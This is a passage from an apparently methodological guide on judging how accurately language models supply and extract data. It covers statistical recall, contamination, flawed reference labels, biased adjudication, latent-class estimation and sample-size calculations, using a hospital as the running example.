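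On the same questions in English, average accuracy was 49.2% for Britain, 50.2% for the United States and 20.1% for Nigeria. Official figures were therefore hard to recall for all three countries, and hardest for Nigeria. British figures also come in tables, so the table format can explain the gap only if people repeat British figures in prose more often than Nigerian ones.

Afolabi and colleagues reject the idea that the Nigerian figures were too new, because the models did no better on the 2006 census (9.2%). This evidence is weak because only three of the 100 questions draw on that census.

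They also conclude that most of the failures reflect missing knowledge, since letting the models answer in English changed average accuracy by less than two points. This rules out trouble with expressing the answer, but a model can store a fact and still fail to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the original passage up to the missing fact and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about it. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, two of them in reverse.

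GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. They had stored obscure facts only a few percentage points less often than popular ones, but their recall of obscure facts was often more than 25 points worse. The hospital could therefore get better population figures by letting the model reason before it answers. However, the facts came from Wikipedia, which is probably in every model's training text, so survey tables may be missing from a model's memory more often.

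### Why a whole table is harder than its cells

Satriani, Veltri and colleagues (2025), in *RelationalFactQA*, asked a model for a table of American counties with their states and areas. The model listed Maricopa County, Arizona, at 8,500 square miles. When they asked for that county's area alone, it gave the correct figure, 9,224.

They then varied the number of columns in the request. Accuracy on a single attribute, such as the state, fell steadily from 1.0 to 0.2 as the table grew from one column to fifty, regardless of the attribute's position. The model could evidently recall the fact, so the likely cause is having to produce many values together.

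On the full set of 696 questions, the expected answer averaged 27 rows and 5 columns. GPT-4.1 had the best score for complete rows, with 24.7% of the reference rows right, and its F1 score for individual cells was 0.654. That gap is weaker evidence than the experiment with columns, because row accuracy is usually lower than cell accuracy anyway and the cell score ignores which row a value is in. A model that attached the right populations to the wrong towns would still earn credit.

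Satriani and colleagues also scored numbers leniently, accepting any within 10% of the reference. Their own example of an error, 8,500 instead of 9,224, would have counted as correct because it is only 7.8% below the reference.

These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle wider tables better. The hospital should still run its check with the same request format it will use for the real work. If it tests one town per request and then asks for a table of 400 towns and six columns, the test may overstate the table's accuracy.

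### Estimates from inside the model

A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, called hidden states, before it produces any text. In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), researchers at the Bank of England, used hidden states to estimate statistics. They gave open models unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was" and recorded the number the model wrote next. They also fitted a linear model to predict the true figure from the hidden states at the end of the sentence, using places whose figures they had.

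To keep the comparison fair, they tested the linear model only on counties from states it had not been fitted on. They measured the rank correlation with the true figures.

For common statistics such as population, the written answers were at least as accurate as the linear model, and they gave the exact population of many large counties. For less common statistics, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue, the linear model was much more accurate. Known figures for about 50 places were enough for it to outperform the written answers on nearly all the variables.

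The written answers for the less common statistics clustered on a few values. Such clustering is a useful warning sign because a checker can detect it without reference values. If the model gives 300 villages populations of 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000, it is probably supplying typical figures, like the program that writes a haemoglobin of 12 for every patient.

The linear model's estimates did not cluster, but they did not match the exact values either. A hospital could use them to rank places by size or fill gaps in a regression, but not when it needs the actual count. The method also requires access to hidden states, which the leading commercial models do not offer.

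### When the training text contains the answers

Contamination means that the material used to test a model was also in its training text. This doesn't matter if the hospital only wants the census count, since a memorised count is what it needs. It becomes a problem when the hospital uses census towns to judge the model's figures for places that have no published figure.

Suppose 300 of the 400 home towns are in the census, and the model gets 285 of them (95%) right. It may have done so only because its training text contained the census. The other 100 places are small settlements that the census does not list separately, so the model had no figure to memorise, and its 95% accuracy is almost no evidence of how well it does on them. The hospital needs a model only for these rows, since it could have downloaded the rest. Buckmann and colleagues had the same problem when they estimated figures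 for small areas from those for larger ones, because they could test the method only where the small-area figures already existed.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) show how large the effect can be in *The Memorization Problem*, where they asked GPT-4o for US economic figures from before and after its training text ended in October 2023.

| Indicator | Mean absolute error before | Mean absolute error after |
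|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| GDP growth | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |

They argue that a correct answer from the earlier period could come from either skill or memory. A wrong answer is also inconclusive, since the model may be imitating somebody who lacks the information.

Telling a model to ignore part of its training data does not help. Lopez-Lira and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and to forecast whether quarterly GDP growth would exceed 2.5%. Its accuracy was 97.6% for quarters before that cutoff and 98.0% for quarters after it, but 40% for quarters after its actual training cutoff.

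Removing names and dates doesn't reliably stop a model from recognizing a text either. GPT-4o identified the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018 from the opening of an earnings call in which every name, number and date had been replaced by a placeholder.

### Checks that limit the role of memory

The most direct check uses figures that did not exist when the training text ended, so a match cannot come from memory of the answer. In *Probing LLM World Models*, Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025) asked models trained before 2024 for quantities from that year, such as Ford's second-quarter vehicle sales.

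Models often do worse on questions resolved after their training ended. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compares each model's accuracy on forecasting questions resolved before and after that point and reports a difference of between 0.05 and 0.26, depending on the model. Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026), in *ChatMacro*, found that ChatGPT's simulated forecasts of past inflation were comparable to existing benchmarks, but its real-time forecasts were largely inaccurate and stale.

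Late figures can misrepresent how well a model estimates present but unpublished quantities. The model may look worse than it is because events nobody foresaw made its forecast fail. It may look better when the figure changes slowly, since a model that memorised last year's population of a town will come close to this year's. The checker should therefore compare the model with a program that repeats the last published value.

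The sample of data from after training ended is usually small, too. Lopez-Lira and colleagues had 17 months of it, and they show that a sample much smaller than the one from before training ended cannot reliably reveal memorisation. The sample also cannot be reused for the next model, which will have been trained on those figures. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy* (2026) avoids this problem by collecting each model's estimate before the official figure is released.

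A model's recall can worsen before the stated end of its training data. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall*, found that Claude Sonnet 3.5's errors on most of four economic series roughly doubled over the year before that date, perhaps because less had been written about those months by then.

If the reference values have never been published, there is no need to check whether they appeared before the model was trained. Chuang and colleagues filled cups, shot glasses and tins with marbles, sweets and coins, and counted how many fitted. The median of 30 answers from Llama 3.1 70B had an average relative error of 0.49, and the median from GPT-4 had one of 1.00, compared with 0.57 for the median of a group of people. By this measure, GPT-4 did no better than a program that always answers 0. Both models are old, and the result covers only counting objects in containers. The hospital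 would have to collect unpublished figures of the kind it needs, perhaps by asking some of the villages for their own registers.

Comparing well-known rows with obscure ones takes less work. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list scholarly publications on 24 topics, some with millions of publications and some with fewer than 50. They checked 8,913 of the references. Accuracy rose with the number of publications on the topic. That number and the size of the model together explained 60% of the variation in accuracy among 16 models. If the hospital sees accuracy fall steadily from cities to small towns, it should expect lower accuracy still for the unlisted villages.

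A flat result would be harder to interpret. It could mean that the model estimates well, that it memorised the small towns too, or that all the rows were fairly well known. Satriani and colleagues found that popularity made no difference in their tests, but they had picked entities that models were likely to know.

An altered table can show whether a model uses the information it is given. Suppose a district has 100,000 inhabitants in four towns, and three of the towns have 40,000, 30,000 and 18,000, so the fourth has 12,000. The checker raises the total to 104,000 and asks for the fourth town's population. A model that calculates will answer 16,000, and one that relies on memory may still answer 12,000.

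In a study cited by Lopez-Lira and colleagues, researchers altered companies' financial statements and GPT-4o's prediction accuracy fell to chance, which they took as a sign of memorisation. The alteration may also have destroyed real information, so the drop alone doesn't prove memorisation. This check also doesn't measure how well a model estimates values when it has no table to work from.

None of these checks can prove that a model has not memorised a value. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that the model might still produce it if the question were worded differently.

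### Which official figure?

A town can have several correct population figures. In an invented example, the 2021 census counted 48,200 people, the official estimate for 2025 is 50,100, and the wider built-up area has 71,000. A model that answers 50,000 is off by 3.7%, 0.2% or 30%, depending on which figure is the reference. If the checker accepts a match with any of the three, a guess is more likely to pass.

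Sources can give different values for the same indicator and country. Afolabi and colleagues found that the World Bank and national health surveys report different fertility rates, so they used one source per indicator across all countries. This makes the scoring consistent, but if a question doesn't name its source, a model that recalls the other source's rate is marked wrong. Most of their questions about Nigeria name the census or survey.

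Statistical agencies also revise their figures. According to *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), the US GDP figure for a given period changes 10.3 times on average, and the unemployment rate 1.9 times. An update to the national accounts in 2023 caused the largest revision, which moved yearly GDP growth by 15.1 percentage points.

Crane and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 3.5 mixed the first published and revised figures for American GDP growth. When they asked for the revised figures, the weighted average that came closest to its answers gave the first published figure a weight of 0.41 and the revised one 0.59. When they asked for the first published figures, the weights were 0.66 and 0.34. If growth was first published as 2.0% and later revised to 3.0%, a request for the revised figure would typically return about 2.6% and a request for the first about 2.3%, neither of which was published.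 Individual answers varied widely around these averages.

The checker should therefore fix the source, edition and reference date before seeing any answers, and put them in the question. Even then, the model may not follow these instructions. *StatGPT* (Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues, 2026), an International Monetary Fund paper, tested chatbots on official statistics. Conversable Economist's *statgpt the dangers of asking ai about statistics* (2026) reproduces the results of one test, in which the researchers asked ChatGPT for the growth rates of seven large economies from the latest issue of the Fund's *World Economic Outlook*. The answers were correct 34% of the time when the researchers repeated the question in one conversation, and 17% of the time in separate conversations.

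The figure was 14% with the report itself loaded, so poor memory cannot be the whole explanation, though this part of the test had only five attempts. Tebrake and colleagues recommend that the model write a query to the official database, which returns the published value. The hospital could fill in the values for the 300 census towns this way and use the model's estimates only for the other 100 places.

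## How often is the reference itself wrong?

If the nurse types 10.3 as Mrs K.'s haemoglobin on arrival and the model correctly gives 10.8, a program that treats the nurse's table as correct will count an error against the model. The hospital therefore needs to know roughly how often its nurse is wrong, and whether the model tends to be wrong on the same letters.

### How often people copy values wrongly

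The best figures on reference errors come from systematic reviews, where people have copied data out of articles by hand for decades. Many reviews use double extraction, in which two people extract the data independently and then settle their differences. In others, a second person checks what the first one entered.

*A randomized trial provided new evidence on the accuracy and efficiency* (2019) compared these methods with 26 pairs of extractors. *Does level of experience matter when abstracting data for systematic reviews?* (E, Saldanha and colleagues) examined individual extractors' work from the same trial. In *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 100 people extracted data on side effects from clinical trials and then cross-checked the results. *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* cites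 an investigation of 201 published reviews of side effects.

| Who extracted the data | Unit counted | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals working alone | value | 19% (more experienced), 21% (less experienced) |
| One person, with a second verifying | value | 16% |
| Two people independently, then settling differences | value | 15% |
| Tang and colleagues' participants, before cross-checking | trial | 60% to 65% |
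| The same participants, after cross-checking | trial | 40% to 45% |
| Authors of the 201 published reviews | trial | 17% |

The rates for values and for trials are not comparable, because one wrong number is enough to spoil a trial.

Cross-checking removed only about a third of the errors in Tang and colleagues' study. Their participants were postgraduate students, according to the preprint, *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* (2024). Experienced reviewers might do better, but the difference between the 19% and the 21% suggests the improvement would be small.

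These error rates depend on a reference too. Saldanha, Smith and colleagues explain in *Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time without compromising the accuracy* that two investigators prepared the answer key for the trial with 26 pairs. E and colleagues counted any difference from that key as an error. Some of the 15% to 21% may therefore be differences of interpretation or mistakes in the key.

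*Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) describes a study in which error rates ranged from 8% to 42% and the reference was the researchers' own review. The article also contains an error of the kind it warns about. It compares double extraction with extraction by one person and verification by another, and reports a 21.7% difference in errors. This is a relative difference in the table notes but a risk difference in the text. If double extraction produces 10 errors per 100 values, the other method would produce about 12 with a relative difference of 21.7%, but about 32 with a risk difference of 21.7 percentage points.

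People's errors are mostly omissions. In the fields for trial results, E and colleagues found more omissions (45%) than incorrect values (5%). Some of a model's apparent fabrications may therefore be correct values that the reference left out, and the hospital should reread them before counting them as errors.

The hospital's own error rate may be much lower. The research assistant in the endometriosis study got 98.4% of fields right, working from one report at a time. Trial articles are longer, and the extractor often has to choose between several plausible numbers.

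### Scoring people and models against the articles

A fairer test scores the model and the people against the same corrected reference. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, did this within six ongoing systematic reviews. In one team, one person extracted the data by hand and another verified them. In a second team, versions of Claude from 2.1 to 3.5 Sonnet extracted the data and a person verified them.

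*Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2024) describes how adjudicators checked two tables of extracted data without knowing which team had produced which. The first adjudicator compared the tables and, where they differed, went back to the article to decide which was wrong. A second reviewed every discrepancy, and a third settled any disagreements between the first two. Where the human extraction was wrong, the adjudicators corrected the reference.

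| | Claude, verified by a person | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Sensitivity | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The reviews supplied 9,341 data elements from 63 studies. Both teams erred mainly by overlooking values, which is why the positive predictive values are so high. The gap in accuracy is only two points, and its confidence intervals may be too narrow if errors cluster within studies. The time saved, a median of 41 minutes per study, is stronger evidence for the assisted method.

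The two tables agreed on only 77.2% of the elements, so the assisted table's measured accuracy would have been almost 14 points lower if Gartlehner and colleagues had used the human table instead of the corrected reference.

Errors do not explain all of that gap. The tables differed on 22.8% of elements, but the two teams' error rates add up to only 20.0%, so on at least 2.8% of elements the tables differed even though neither was wrong. Gartlehner attributes such cases to vague definitions. For instance, one team might extract results for everybody who entered a trial, while the other extracts them only for those who completed it as planned.

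In the preliminary results, the error rate also depended on the source documents, and it varied much more between reviews than between methods. In a review on the mental health of children and adolescents, the human team got 6.5% of elements wrong and the assisted team 5.5%. In a review on bereavement care, the human team got 15.4% wrong and the assisted team 13.6%.

*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025) tested a system called otto-SR on 4,495 data points from 495 studies, after blinded adjudicators had corrected the data extracted by the original reviews. The system extracted 93.1% of values correctly, compared with 79.7% for graduate-level researchers. The models in the two studies scored within about two points of each other, but the people were more than nine points apart. Whether a model beats people therefore depends heavily on which people are tested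 and which articles they read.

The otto-SR study also shows that a reference can be incomplete. The system searched again for studies eligible for twelve published reviews, and people checked the discrepancies. It found 114, compared with 64 in the original reviews. Scoring against the original lists would have counted many of these correct finds as false positives.

### Errors in ready-made test sets

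A hospital that doesn't want to build its own reference may choose a model by its score on a public benchmark. Goh and Mueller (2025), in *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes*, argue that such scores deserve little trust. They work for Cleanlab, which sells tools for detecting errors in data, and they used its software for the audit. They report mistakes or inconsistencies in the reference values of three benchmarks, which cover financial news, lease contracts, and personal information such as names and credit card numbers.

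The examples make it plausible that these references contain mistakes, but Goh and Mueller publish no error rate, so nobody can work out how much a model's score should change. Their company also has a commercial interest in the finding.

They released four replacement test sets, which they checked with leading language models and Cleanlab's software. This could bias the new sets towards those models, since any mistake the models shared would have remained. In repairing the financial test set, they also removed five fields with ambiguous or overlapping definitions, so a model's score on the new version doesn't cover those fields.

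On the set of data tables, five models got between 82.9% and 96.4% of fields right. On the set of insurance claims, the same five scored between 75.0% and 77.5%, although they differ a lot in strength. When strong and weak models score nearly the same, errors in the reference or strict matching rules may be lowering all their scores. The documents may also lack some of the information the models were asked for.

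Vinatier, Freyermuth and colleagues (2026), in *Core open science practices in major medical journals*, counted the errors in part of their reference. Three master's students read 303 articles, with two students independently reading each one, and recorded practices such as whether the researchers offered to share their data. Vinatier settled their disagreements. Three Llama models then answered the same questions, and Vinatier rechecked some of the labels where the models and the reference disagreed.

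| Practice | Labels rechecked | Reference labels corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Data sharing | 66 | 21 |
| Use of a reporting guideline | 60 | 10 |
| Registration of the study in advance | 55 | 10 |

About a third of the rechecked data-sharing labels were wrong. This rate can't be applied to the whole reference, because the rechecked labels were ones that disagreed with a model, and errors are more likely there. The 21 corrections are 7% of the 303 articles, but nobody rechecked the other 237, so the true rate could be higher. Vinatier and colleagues attribute most of the corrections to unclear definitions and few to oversight, even though the students had trained on ten articles first.

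### What a flawed reference does to a score

For a yes-or-no field, the effect is easy to calculate. Let *a* be the model's accuracy and *r* the accuracy of the reference, and suppose that their errors are independent. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer to give. The expected agreement is

ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

If the model is right 98% of the time and the nurse 90% of the time, and their mistakes on a yes/no field are independent, they will agree on 88.4% of letters (88.2% where both are right and 0.2% where both are wrong). A perfect model would agree with the nurse on 90%. In fields with many possible values, such as haemoglobin, two independent mistakes rarely coincide, so the agreement is close to *ar*, the product of the two accuracies.

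Errors in the reference also shrink the differences between models. With this nurse as the reference, a model that is right 94% of the time would score 85.2%, and a real gap of 4 points would appear as 3.2 points.

Someone who knows *r* can solve the formula for the model's accuracy:

a = (agreement − (1 − r)) / (2r − 1)

With an agreement of 0.884 and an *r* of 0.90, this gives a model accuracy of 98%. The result depends heavily on *r*. If the checker assumes the nurse is right 95% of the time, the same agreement implies a model accuracy of only 92.7%. If the checker assumes 88%, the formula gives more than 100%, a clear sign that the assumption is wrong.

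The formula fails when the model and the nurse make the same mistakes. Suppose the study needs the haemoglobin on arrival, but many letters print the value at discharge in a box at the top and mention the arrival value further down. If the nurse and the model both copy the number in the box, they will agree on a wrong value. If they share enough errors, their rate of agreement will be higher than the model's accuracy.

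In a yes-or-no field, agreement with the nurse overstates the model's accuracy when the model shares more than half of the nurse's errors. This is because a shared error counts as agreement even though the model is wrong, and the model's correct value counts as disagreement when only the nurse is wrong.

### Rechecking only the disagreements

Many researchers recheck the records where the model and the reference differ, and correct any errors they find in the reference. This finds errors efficiently, but it can mislead. Suppose the nurse is right on 90% of 1,000 letters, and a perfect adjudicator rereads every letter on which the nurse and a model disagree. The table compares two models.

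| | Model A, errors independent of the nurse's | Model B, most errors shared with the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 98% | 90% |
| Letters on which only the model is wrong | 18 | 20 |
| Letters on which only the nurse is wrong | 98 | 20 |
| Letters on which both are wrong | 2 | 80 |
| Agreement with the nurse | 88.4% | 96.0% |
| Score after rechecking the disagreements | 98.2% | 98.0% |

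Rechecking almost fully corrects model A's score, which was too low, but it raises model B's score, which was already six points too high. Afterwards the two models look equally good, although B makes five times as many errors as A.

The correction can raise a model's score but never lower it. The model has already lost the point for each letter on which it disagrees with the nurse, and the adjudicator either confirms the loss or gives the point back. The adjudicator never reviews letters on which the model gained a point by repeating the nurse's mistake.

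*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu et al., 2026) rechecked two benchmarks in this way. Each item is a news article with a summary, and the reference label records whether the summary contains anything the article does not support. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the same summaries. Two members of the research team then adjudicated cases where the models and the original label did not all agree.

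The models' measured accuracy rose on both benchmarks, by 2.3 to 8.5 percentage points. When both models contradicted the original label, the adjudicators sided with the models in about 71% of cases on one benchmark and 87% on the other. Some of the original labels were probably wrong, so part of the rise may well come from correcting them.

The procedure favoured the models in other ways too. The adjudicators saw the models' answers and written reasons. When the two adjudicators disagreed, the team took a majority vote over five labels, two of which came from the models being tested, so two models that agreed with each other could always outvote the original label. Atasoy and colleagues also kept every label on which the models and the original had agreed, and rechecked only 100 of the 242 disputed cases on the larger benchmark. They assumed that the other 142 would have turned out the same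 way.

A stricter rule for rechecking reference values doesn't remove the bias. *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, a study of sorting articles for a systematic review, rechecked a human label only when all ten runs of a model disagreed with it. Two reviewers, who saw the model's classification, changed five labels from "include" to "exclude", which left 93 articles to include. Ten runs of one model can all make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

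### Blind adjudication and a sample of the agreements

Blinding guards against adjudicators' bias for or against the model. The hospital can show the adjudicator the letter and both values, in random order and in the same format, because "2026-03-04" next to "4/3/26" would reveal which value the model wrote. It also helps if the adjudicator had no part in building the system, unlike Vinatier, who helped write the prompts for the Llama models before judging their disagreements with the reference.

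A model's explanation can help an adjudicator find the right sentence in a long document, but a fluent explanation of a wrong answer can persuade the adjudicator to accept it. One compromise is for the adjudicator to decide before reading the explanation. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, used this order in a study of factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. Annotators first marked the errors, and GPT-5 searched for others. Medical experts and professional fact-checkers then judged 834 sections of text. In nearly all of these, the annotators had disagreed with each other or with GPT-5.

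The first annotators missed many errors. When they disagreed with the medical experts, the annotator had nearly always accepted a section in which the expert found an error. GPT-5 also missed errors, including some that annotators had caught, so searching with both found more errors than either did alone.

But the adjudicators did not always agree with each other. When two medical experts judged the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, and two fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. Oami and colleagues found similar disagreement in data from sepsis trials, where two reviewers who classified the models' outcome values as right or wrong agreed on 76% to 87% of them, depending on the model.

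The medical experts found errors in 84% of the sections they saw. A high share is expected because the sections came from a pool of suspicious cases, but people who expect errors may also report them too readily. Cecil and Freedman warn that scores against such a reference are biased estimates for ordinary text.

If the adjudicator also reviews some records on which the model and the nurse agree, the adjudicator can no longer assume that every record contains a mistake, and the hospital can find errors that the model and the nurse both made. These records must be a random sample of the agreements, because a person choosing them will tend to pick letters that look odd.

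For model B, the nurse and the model agreed on 960 letters and were both wrong on 80 of them. In a random sample of 120 agreed letters, the adjudicator would find about 10 errors. The hospital can then combine the two groups according to their size. Agreed letters make up 96% of the total, and the model is right on 110 out of 120 of them. Disputed letters make up 4%, and the model is right on half of those:

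0.96 × 110/120 + 0.04 × 20/40 = 0.90

This is the model's true accuracy. For model A, a sample of the same size would most likely contain no errors, and the estimate would stay near 98%.

An audit only works if the auditor doesn't repeat the original mistake. A second nurse applying the same misleading rule would repeat it, so for haemoglobin the hospital would do better to compare the sampled values with the laboratory's database.

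Researchers can also keep the original score and publish the corrections separately. *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model* did so with 1,700 labels from 100 clinical notes. Two annotators agreed on 90.3% of the labels. One of them, the senior neurologist, settled the other 165, choosing their own original label 93 times and their colleague's 72 times. After finalizing the reference, the researchers reviewed GPT-5.2's disagreements with it to find their causes, but left the reference and the main scores unchanged. Readers can then see that the main score may be too low and how much of the shortfall the reviewers attribute to the reference.

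### Estimating accuracy without a trusted reference

Latent-class methods do not need a correct reference. They treat the true value as unobserved and estimate each source's accuracy from how often the sources agree.

The arithmetic is simplest for a yes-or-no field in which each source is equally reliable on both answers. Suppose the hospital has a model and two nurses. If all their errors are independent, the model's accuracy *a* follows from the three rates of agreement:

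(2a − 1)² = (2A₁ − 1)(2A₂ − 1) / (2A₃ − 1)

A₁ and A₂ are the model's agreement with each nurse, and A₃ is the agreement between the nurses. The model's accuracy can be calculated from these without deciding which nurse was right. If the model agrees with each nurse on 88.4% of letters and the nurses agree with each other on 82%, the right side is 0.768² / 0.64, or 0.9216. The square root is 0.96, so the model's accuracy is 98%.

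A fuller version gives each source separate error rates for "yes" and "no". With three sources, there are seven unknowns, including the true share of "yes" answers, and the eight possible patterns of answers provide exactly seven independent proportions. With only two sources, there are five unknowns and three proportions, so the method needs extra information, such as a second group of patients with a different share of "yes" answers.

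The independence assumption is strong, because all the sources tend to make errors on the same difficult letters. It is especially doubtful when two of the sources are language models. Suppose that two models are each right 90% of the time and share most of their errors, so that they agree on 96% of letters. A nurse who is right 95% of the time, with independent errors, agrees with each model on 86%. The formula then gives an estimated accuracy of 98% for each model and 87.5% for the nurse, so the most accurate source appears to be the least accurate.

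With a fourth source, the checker has more observed proportions than unknowns and can test whether the assumptions fit the data. But a third language model would probably make the same errors as the first two. The hospital needs a source whose errors have different causes, such as the operating theatre's log for whether a patient had surgery, though it may not have one for a judgement like pain.

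## How many records must be checked, and how certain is the result?

If the hospital has 10,000 discharge letters, a nurse can reread only a sample. The accuracy in the sample will differ somewhat from the accuracy in the whole table. The size of the difference depends on how many letters the nurse rereads, how the hospital chose them, and whether the errors are scattered or concentrated in a few letters.

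### Choosing the letters

In a random sample, every record has the same chance of selection. *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline* (Simmons, Evans and colleagues, 2025) used a convenience sample instead. It tested an older model, Llama 3-70B, on 24 of the 151 studies in an earlier review of pandemic measures, chosen to include every study design. Reviewers rated 68% of the 173 extracted values acceptable. No formula can use that result to estimate the acceptance rate for the other 127 studies, because nobody knows how the chosen studies differ from the rest.

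A stratified sample draws records at random within each important group, so every group is represented. Suppose 9,000 of the hospital's letters are typed and 1,000 are scans. A random sample of 200 would contain only about 20 scans. The hospital can instead draw 100 typed letters and 100 scans at random, and weight each group's accuracy by its share of all the letters. If the model gets 99% of the sampled typed letters and 80% of the sampled scans right, the estimated accuracy for the whole table is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 80%, or 97.1%. The unweighted average of the two groups, 89.5%, would be far too low.

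### Letters that shaped the instructions

The hospital will probably try several versions of its instructions on some letters before it settles on one. It cannot also use those letters to test the version it chooses. Suppose it tries 20 versions on the same 50 letters and every version is really right 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 97% on average, by luck. Different versions tend to fail on the same letters, so the real inflation from luck would be smaller. But the score is also inflated because people write rules to fix the particular errors they have seen.

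Simmons and colleagues had also used three of the 24 studies in their test to develop the prompts, and they acknowledge that this may have biased the result. Such a bias is sometimes harmless because it favours the method that does worse. In *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository*, Yuan and Ramanathan (2026) compared a fixed sequence of steps for copying curves out of physics papers with an AI agent that chose its own steps. They had refined the fixed sequence on papers from the test set, which should have favoured it. It still succeeded on only 20.9% of the curves, against 52.6% for the agent, so the overlap cannot explain the agent's lead.

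The hospital should set aside its test letters before anybody writes instructions. If a nurse finds errors in the test letters and someone changes the instructions to prevent those errors, the letters become development material, so the next test needs new ones.

### The sample-size formula

For a yes-or-no outcome such as right or wrong, the usual formula for the number of independent cases is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / E²

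where p is the expected accuracy and E is the margin of error, half the width of the 95% confidence interval. Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026), in *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, used it to check tables that language models and fixed rules had extracted from 300,720 discharge summaries in MIMIC, a public hospital dataset. They expected an accuracy of at least 0.80 and wanted a margin of 6 percentage points:

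3.8416 × 0.80 × 0.20 / 0.06² = 170.7

This rounds up to 171 letters for each section of the summary, such as allergies or medications. The formula does not include the size of the full dataset, so a random sample of 171 is about as informative for 300,720 letters as for 10,000.

| Expected accuracy | Margin of 6 points | Margin of 3 points | Margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 267 | 1,068 | 9,604 |
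| 80% | 171 | 683 | 6,147 |
| 95% | 51 | 203 | 1,825 |

Halving the margin of error requires four times as many letters. A hospital that has no estimate of the accuracy can assume 50%, which gives the largest required sample.

After Schwethelm and colleagues had frozen the extraction process, three doctors compared the extracted items with the original text. In the ten sections they reviewed, accuracy per item ranged from 92.2% to 99.8%, with margins of error of 0.32 to 3.81 percentage points. These margins were well within the target because accuracy was higher than the assumed 80%. The share of letters without any error was lower. For past medical history it was 72.8%, with a margin of 6.43 points, which misses the target. A hospital that needs whole records to be right should therefore use the expected share of records without any error in the formula.

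These margins cover only random sampling error. For the discharge medications, the doctors marked 551 of 2,281 items as ambiguous, and the reported 97.2% excludes them. Counting them all as errors would give about 74%. That would be too harsh, since most of the dispute was about letters that omitted a drug's strength, but how these items are counted can change the result by far more than the published margin of 1.17 points.

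### No errors in a hundred values

Suppose a nurse checks 100 randomly chosen values and finds no errors. If 3% of the values in the table were wrong, the chance of drawing 100 correct ones would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. The check therefore rules out error rates above about 3% with 95% confidence, but up to about 300 values in a column of 10,000 could still be wrong. If n independent values contain no errors, the upper limit on the error rate at this confidence level is about 3/n, so showing that fewer than 1% are wrong takes about 300 values without an error.

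The common interval formula, accuracy ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), fails here. With no errors it gives a margin of zero, as if the nurse had read everything. With 2 errors in 100 it gives an interval from 95.3% to 100.7%. The Wilson interval, which handles small counts better, runs from 93.0% to 99.4%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the common formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem, which justifies the formula for large samples.)

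### Errors that come in bunches

All of these calculations assume that errors are independent, but errors tend to cluster in a few difficult letters. If the nurse checks 20 fields in each of 50 letters, the hospital has 1,000 values, but they may provide little more information than 50 independent values would.

The size of the effect follows from a short derivation. Score each value 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let σ² be the variance of a score. Let ρ be the correlation between two scores from the same document. The total score of a document with m values then has a variance of mσ² from the values themselves, plus ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of values. The sum is

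mσ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Independent values would give mσ² alone. The factor in brackets is called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The design effect multiplies the variance, so its square root multiplies the width of the confidence interval. Dividing the number of values by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent values that would be equally informative.

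Gartlehner and colleagues compared assisted and human data extraction on 9,341 data elements from 63 studies, or about 148 per study. The table shows how the margin of error around the assisted method's 91.0% accuracy would change with the correlation among elements from the same study.

| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Margin (points) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 9,341 |
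| 0.01 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 3,777 |
| 0.05 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1,117 |
| 0.30 | 45 | 3.9 | 207 |
| 1 | 148 | 7.1 | 63 |

With a ρ of 0.05, the interval is nearly three times as wide as it would be for independent values. The published results do not report the correlation, so 0.05 is an illustrative assumption. The calculation also assumes that every study supplied the same number of elements.

Schwethelm and colleagues publish both the number of items and margins that allow for clustering, so their results can be used to estimate roughly the effect of clustering in real letters. The third column below gives the margin from the common formula, which assumes that all the items are independent.

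| Section | Items counted | Margin if independent | Published margin | Implied design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical examination | 3,709 | 0.69 | 1.83 | 7.1 |
| Past medical history | 2,725 | 0.80 | 1.48 | 3.4 |
| Discharge medications | 1,730 | 0.78 | 1.17 | 2.3 |
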